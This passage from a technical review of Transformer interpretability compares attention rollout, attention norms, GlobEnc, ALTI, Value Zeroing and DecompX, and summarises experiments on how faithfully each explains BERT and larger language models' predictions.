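| Norms, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout's 48.6% is half of 97.1% because rollout assumes an equal split between the residual connection and attention. The measured ratio is much lower because the vectors from the residual connection are much longer than those from attention. In the "so dull" example, changing the split to 80% residual and 20% attention lowers the share of "dull" from 0.55 to 0.24, which reverses rollout's ranking of the two words.

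The result also corrects Kobayashi's earlier analysis, which used the norms of attention alone. Those norms showed which tokens contribute most to a head's output, but not how large that output is compared with the vector it is added to. A token can therefore dominate a head's output and still make up a small part of the new vector. Measured by those norms, 85.2% of the mixture seemed to come from other tokens.

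The low average was stable across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, at 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It varies more with model size, from 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large. Ratios for individual tokens in BERT-base range from 1.3% to 61.3%. Hidden words, which the model has to infer from their context, have ratios of 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall.

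Kobayashi and colleagues give several reasons why attention adds so little. They estimate that the transformation f shortens a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base, and heads also give much of their weight to tokens whose transformed vectors are especially short. Layer normalization then shrinks the contribution from attention further. The first reason doesn't hold for RoBERTa-base, where f lengthens a typical vector by a factor of 1.30 but the mixing ratio is even lower than in BERT-base.

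### What a low ratio means for the dispute

If most of a token's vector bypasses attention, changing the attention weights may have little effect on it. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers could replace the learned weights in many heads with equal ones and lose almost no performance. The same explanation does not apply to Jain and Wallace's shuffling results, because their recurrent classifiers had no residual connection around attention and the output layer received only the weighted sum.

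For Transformers, the low ratio weakens the case for explaining a prediction with a heatmap from one layer, because the heatmap covers only a small part of what goes into each new vector. Attention still matters, however, because it is the only component that moves information between positions. A BERT classifier typically uses the final vector at [CLS]. The initial vector there is identical for every text, so everything the final vector contains about a particular text must have arrived through attention.

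Small amounts of mixing in each layer can also add up to a lot across the whole model. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of the old vector, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end (0.81^12 ≈ 0.08). This calculation is rough because vector lengths do not behave exactly like shares, and a token can get back some of its own information from other tokens.

### Putting norms inside rollout

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) kept rollout's multiplication through the layers but replaced the attention weights with norms. It also included the second residual connection and second layer normalization, which follow the feed-forward network. It left out the feed-forward network's output because the network's non-linear step does not split neatly into one piece per token.

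They tested several versions on BERT models trained to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) or detect hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the average rank correlation between each version's scores and a gradient-based measure of word importance.

| Version of rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, equal split | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
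| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, equal split | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual connection and first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both residual connections and normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Dropping each of rollout's two assumptions raises the correlation on SST-2. Replacing weights with norms while keeping the equal split raises it from −0.24 to 0.48, and also using the actual residual connection raises it to 0.73. Tracing through the layers helps too, since GlobEnc's scores from layer 12 alone reach only 0.41.

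The fifth row, Kobayashi's exact decomposition from 2021, is awkward for the norm-based approach because it does about as badly as the original rollout. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two layer normalizations in each layer have a few extreme scales that work against each other. They suspect that the second normalization partly undoes the stretching done by the first, so stopping between the two distorts the analysis. An approximation that covered nearly the whole layer was therefore more useful than the exact decomposition, which covered only half of it.

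The 18.8% mixing ratio comes from the same halfway point. The ratio probably isn't badly distorted, since it was already down to 22.3% before layer normalization. But a vector's length depends on how the model has scaled its entries, and a later component can change that scaling.

GlobEnc's results are much better than rollout's, but when Modarressi and colleagues call their method faithful, they again rely on agreement with gradients.

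Researchers have also used norms to improve rollout outside language. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) studies a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. The paper applies a version of rollout that adjusts each token's weight by how much the value matrix stretches or shrinks its vector. The share of importance falling on skin rose in all 141 clips, and the median share rose from 0.57 to 0.68. People would expect to find a pulse signal on skin, so this is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than that it is faithful.

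### Feed-forward networks

GlobEnc's main omission is the feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical Transformer layer. This network processes each position separately, but each position's vector already combines information from several tokens, and a non-linear step can strengthen one token's contribution and weaken another's.

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) included this step using integrated gradients. This method increases the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. Suppose the tokens' contributions to one unit of the network add up to S, and the unit's output is g(S). The method then gives each token the same fraction of g(S) as it supplied of S. The pieces again add up to the output, as the norm-based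 method requires. However, this is one reasonable way of dividing a non-linear output among the tokens, whereas the sum inside an attention head already has a separate term for each token.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that feed-forward networks change which tokens contribute most, often strengthening links between pieces of the same word or between words in a set phrase. But the components that follow undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, and layer normalization shrinks the few entries where the network has most effect. They scored the change due to the feed-forward network on a scale where 0 means the ranking of contributions stays the same. The average score was 0.21 for BERT and 0.15 for GPT-2. When they ignored the 1% of entries that normalization scales down most, these averages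 dropped to 0.09 and 0.02. GlobEnc's omission of the feed-forward network may therefore matter less than the network's parameter count suggests, although the cancellation is weaker in some layers, including layers 10 and 11 of BERT.

### How researchers interpret rollout now

Rollout remains popular in its original form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists it as one of two standard methods for Transformers. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) use rollout to describe how attention spreads information between inputs, "not as a causal explanation or faithful attribution" of the whole model. They note that it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and feed-forward networks.

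Their models predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements, with one token for each. As they added layers, rollout's rows became almost identical, so every token's final vector appeared to contain the same mixture of inputs. The largest difference between two rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while the accuracy of the predictions barely changed.

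Much of this convergence probably comes from rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If every token had the same attention weights, averaging with the identity matrix would halve the differences between rows in each layer, leaving about one-millionth of the original difference after 20 layers. If 80% went through the residual connection instead, about 1% would remain. The true split in these models may differ from BERT's, but the assumed split can strongly affect the result in a deep model. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) also treats the equal split as a modelling choice, and points out that it is not literally true of DINOv2, an image model that learns how to scale each branch.

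Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with a gradient-based method for attributing predictions to inputs. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on the number of layers. Across all 72 measurements, the correlation between the rankings was close to zero.

Rollout also produces the same importance scores whichever prediction one wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it uses only the attention weights, which are fixed once the model has processed the input. For a film review, it therefore marks the same words as important for the label "positive" as for "negative". Replacing the weights with norms does not solve this problem, because the norms do not depend on the label either.

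## Whether a large norm means influence on the prediction

A norm measures only a vector's length, but whether a token pushes a model towards "positive" or "negative" depends on the vector's direction.

### What length leaves out

Contributions with large norms can cancel each other out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head's three tokens have transformed vectors (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), with attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their contributions have norms of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.2, so the first two tokens account for 94% of the total. But those two contributions cancel, and the head's output is (0, 0.2), which comes entirely from the third token. That token has 20% of the attention weight but only 6% of the total norm.

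The first two tokens do matter. Without the first one's contribution, the output would be (−1.6, 0.2). A norm measures how far the head's output would move if one token's contribution were removed and everything else stayed the same, so it doesn't show the combined effect of several tokens.

In the second example, two tokens have the same transformed vector, (3, 0), and weights of 0.7 and 0.1. Swapping the weights leaves the output unchanged but also swaps the norms, from 2.1 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 2.1. Jain and Wallace's objection that very different weights can give the same prediction therefore applies to norms too. Exact duplicates are rare, but Brunner and colleagues found that shifts of weight can cancel out in longer texts, which raises the same problem. Norms remove the ambiguity only where it involves tokens such as [SEP], whose vectors are close to zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply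 also applies to norms, since a trained model computes one set of weights for each text, and therefore one set of norms.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give an equation for how direction affects a prediction. When a language model answers a yes-or-no question, its preference between the answers is z · v, where z is its final vector and v is a fixed direction for that pair of answers. (The preference is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.) If deleting part of the input changes z by Δz, the preference changes by

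Δℓ = Δz · v = ||Δz|| ||v|| cos(Δz, v)

A change at right angles to v has no effect, however large it is, but even a small change along v can matter a lot. Suppose the head in the first example fed directly into such an answer. With v = (0, 1), its first two tokens would have no effect, separately or together. With v = (1, 0), their norms would be the same, but each would have a strong effect, one for the answer and one against it.

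### A test of polarity

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether explanation methods get an input's polarity right, meaning whether it supports or opposes the prediction. They removed the token or image region with the largest absolute score and measured how the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They counted a violation if the score was positive but confidence rose, or if the score was negative but confidence fell. Norms are never negative, so a norm fails this test whenever removing the top-ranked input raises confidence.

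They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results. The simpler models in the table are mostly recurrent or convolutional networks with attention. GenAtt combines attention weights with their gradients through all the layers of a Transformer.

| Violation rate (%) | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × norm | 24.4 | 42.3 |
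| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| GenAtt | – | 21.2 |

Norms did better than attention weights in both columns, but in Transformers they were only slightly better than random scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods whose scores cannot be negative did worst, which matches the table's results for the simpler models. In Transformers, however, input × gradient did worst, and its scores can be negative.

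A further experiment suggests that the missing sign is only part of the problem. On Yelp reviews, attention weights had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying them by the sign of the gradient lowered the rate to 16%, and multiplying by its size, which leaves every score positive, lowered it to 15%. Using both lowered it to 2%. On a news-topic task, the size lowered the rate from 28% to 7% and the sign only to 18%, while on questions about images the two were nearly equal, at 25% and 27%. Many violations therefore seem to happen because a method ranks the wrong input first.

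Kobayashi and colleagues never proposed norms as a measure of direction. They wrote about the "amount of information" a head collects, and by "output" they meant the output of attention, not the model's prediction. Another of Liu's measures is fairer to norms because it ignores signs. It correlates each method's scores with the total change in the model's output when inputs are removed. Norms had a higher correlation than attention weights in the simpler models (0.48 against 0.41) but a much lower one in Transformers (0.14 against 0.36).

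The Transformer figures are still weak evidence against norms, because Liu and colleagues computed them from the last attention layer alone. GlobEnc had already shown that tracing norms back through earlier layers can help considerably. Both Transformers answered questions about images, so the results may not hold for text. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings do not make attention-based explanations meaningless.

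### Comparing each contribution with the output

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) kept Kobayashi's way of splitting a layer's output into one vector per token but replaced the norm. They point out that the transformed vectors point in many directions, especially in early layers, so two vectors with the same norm can affect the layer's output very differently. A few entries in Transformer vectors are also much larger than the rest, and they dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every entry.

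Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's vector y_j is to the whole output y:

c_j = max(0, ||y||₁ − ||y − y_j||₁), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens

Here ||·||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the cancellation example, ALTI gives the third token a share of 1 and the other two a share of 0. These shares match where the output came from, but they don't show that removing either of the first two tokens would change the output considerably. ALTI also gives 0 to a vector that points the same way as the output but is three times as long.

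Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods by deleting the tokens each one ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. Both methods combined layers with rollout, and ALTI used Euclidean distance, so only the comparison with the output differed. For BERT on the SST-2 sentiment task, the average fall was 0.300 with ALTI and 0.134 with norms. ALTI also did better in all the other combinations of three models and four datasets. Switching ALTI to the ||·||₁ distance increased the fall only to 0.317, so most of the gain over norms came from comparing each vector with the output.

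This test used the norms from Kobayashi's 2021 decomposition, which was already known to work poorly inside rollout. GlobEnc is a stronger baseline. It scored 0.174 on SST-2, below every gradient-based method, but beat all of them on Yelp. Like norms, ALTI leaves out the classifier and so cannot give separate explanations for "positive" and "negative", a limitation Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge.

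### Value Zeroing

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) measure influence by changing the model's computation, a method they call Value Zeroing. Within one layer, they replace a token's value vector with zeros in every head and recompute the vectors of the other tokens. They leave the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights also stay the same. After running the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network, they measure the cosine distance between each token's new vector and the original.

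Value Zeroing is closely related to norm-based analysis. Setting a value vector to zero changes a head's output by exactly αf(x), so Kobayashi's norm is the size of the change in the head's output. Value Zeroing measures the change at the end of the layer instead, and uses angle rather than length.

Mohebbi and colleagues compared the two on grammar tasks in which a single word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is "pictures". BERT was right 96% of the time before further training on these tasks and 99% afterwards, so it must have been using the cue in most cases.

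Their first evaluation measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue. Attention weights did worse than random scores, norms did clearly better, and Value Zeroing did best. The second tested whether each method highlights the cue in the same layers where the hidden word's vector best predicts whether the answer is singular or plural. To find those layers, they trained a classifier on the vectors from each layer, which is called probing. The third compared each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout, with blank-out scores. The table gives the rank correlations for the last two evaluations, before and after the further training.

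| | Probing, before | Probing, after | Blank-out, before | Blank-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

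Value Zeroing has the highest score in every column, but its lead over simple norms on probing is small, given that the correlation is computed across only 12 layers. GlobEnc and ALTI are at a disadvantage in the probing columns, where Mohebbi and colleagues used them without rollout. All the correlations with blank-out scores are low, including Value Zeroing's.

The extended norms did worse than the simple ones, the reverse of the result of the GlobEnc experiments for the residual connection. Mohebbi and colleagues make a related criticism of Kobayashi's context-mixing ratio. They argue that the old vector dominates the ratio because it is so long, even though that vector already carries context from earlier layers. The ratio still describes how much new mixing happens in one layer.

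Which version of norms looks best evidently depends on how they are evaluated, and Mohebbi and colleagues accept that their evaluations are not definitive, because there is "no gold standard of what happens inside a model". Agreement with an established method is a poor substitute. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared five such methods and found an average Kendall's τ of only 0.27 between them, or 0.11 on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to judge explanations. This weakens the gradient comparisons in Jain and Wallace's paper and those used to support rollout and GlobEnc.

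### Carrying the vectors to the classifier

In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object that the blank-out comparison relied on rollout and on a "naive evaluation metric". Rollout requires a single number for each pair of tokens, so any method that uses it must discard the vectors' directions after every layer. DecompX avoids this by keeping each input token's vector separate throughout the model.

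In the first layer, DecompX splits the output as Kobayashi's method does. Each later layer transforms the separate pieces in the same way as it transforms their sum. At the non-linear step in the feed-forward network, DecompX divides each unit's output among the tokens in proportion to what they supplied, as Kobayashi's 2023 analysis does. It also divides the model's constant vectors among the tokens. Finally, it passes the pieces through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative number for each label. The numbers for a label add up to the model's score for that label.

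This solves the polarity problem without using norms. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based ones in tests of faithfulness. However, its numbers still depend on how one chooses to divide the non-linear step and the constants. It also takes the attention weights as given, as do norms, ALTI and Value Zeroing within a layer. A word such as "not" might affect a prediction mainly by changing how much attention other words receive, and none of these methods would attribute that effect to it.

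### Tests on larger language models

Two studies from 2026 tested attention on larger language models, but neither tested ||αf(x)||. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for most of their experiments. They randomly blanked out input tokens and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Each token's score set its chance of being kept in one test and its chance of being removed in another.

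An earlier version of these tests favoured methods that give high scores to everything, because those methods kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Value Zeroing kept 8. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text.

With this correction, no method was clearly best at finding tokens sufficient to preserve the prediction, and most beat random scores only when over half of the text remained. In the removal test, where higher is better, attention weights scored 0.768 and Value Zeroing 0.766 on one model, both slightly below random scores at 0.779. On the other model they scored 0.507 and 0.516, slightly above random scores at 0.499. Value Zeroing did not repeat its success on BERT's grammar tasks in these tests.

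Their own method, Grad-ELLM, is the closest of those they tested to norm-based analysis. It gives token i the score

max(0, g · λ_i v_i)

where v_i is the value vector, λ_i is a softened version of the attention weight, and g is the gradient of the predicted word's score with respect to the output of attention. Norm-based analysis would take the length of a vector like λ_i v_i, whereas Grad-ELLM measures how far it points in the direction that makes the predicted word more likely. It had the highest average in the removal test on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. But it did slightly worse than raw attention weights in the test of which tokens preserve the prediction, so taking direction into account did not help on both measures.

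Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one. They gave 11 Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the effect on each model's preference. They measured agreement between pairs of models with r², the share of variation in one model's results that the other's results account for.

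Attention weights correlated strongly between models, with a median r² of 0.904 among the open models. The effects of deleting sentences correlated much less, with a median r² of 0.399 among the open models and 0.451 among all 11. One model's attention weights accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another's deletion effects, partly because attention weights are never negative and many of the effects were. But models with nearly the same attention can evidently depend on different sentences, so stable attention patterns are not evidence that attention explains the answer.

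Chlenski and colleagues measured the length of a different vector, Δz, the change in the model's final vector after a deletion. The open models agreed well on its length (0.843) but poorly on its alignment with v (0.201). Length alone accounted for 10.8% of the variation in the size of another model's deletion effects, or 42.5% when they counted only the sentences in the prompt's passage. This supports the idea that length measures amount, and shows how much a prediction can depend on direction. Kobayashi's norms might behave differently, because they come from a single run of the model with no deletion. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not give users the necessary probabilities.

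### What Jain and Wiegreffe concluded together

By the time of their joint talk in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed on most of what had divided their papers. Both accepted that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and model. They agreed that researchers should test faithfulness and plausibility separately. Because there is no ground truth for faithfulness, researchers also have to persuade others that their criteria are meaningful. Jain and Wiegreffe also warned against analogies with human attention, since heatmaps are easy to produce and "cognitively satisfying".

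Jain and Wiegreffe also thought the question had become less important. They said attention is "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", meaning explanations of single predictions. They linked this to a shift in the tasks researchers care about, from classifying short texts to benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers had also become more interested in the general mechanisms of Transformers, and Jain and Wiegreffe considered attention still important for studying those.

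Their list of ways to make attention scores more interpretable includes effective attention and attention flow but not norms. They discuss Kobayashi's 2020 paper under the specialization of heads in linguistic tasks, next to Clark's study of BERT. This fits Kobayashi's stated interest in what attention captures about language. But norms and effective attention both correct for attention weight that contributes little to a head's output, so the paper could equally have appeared in that list.
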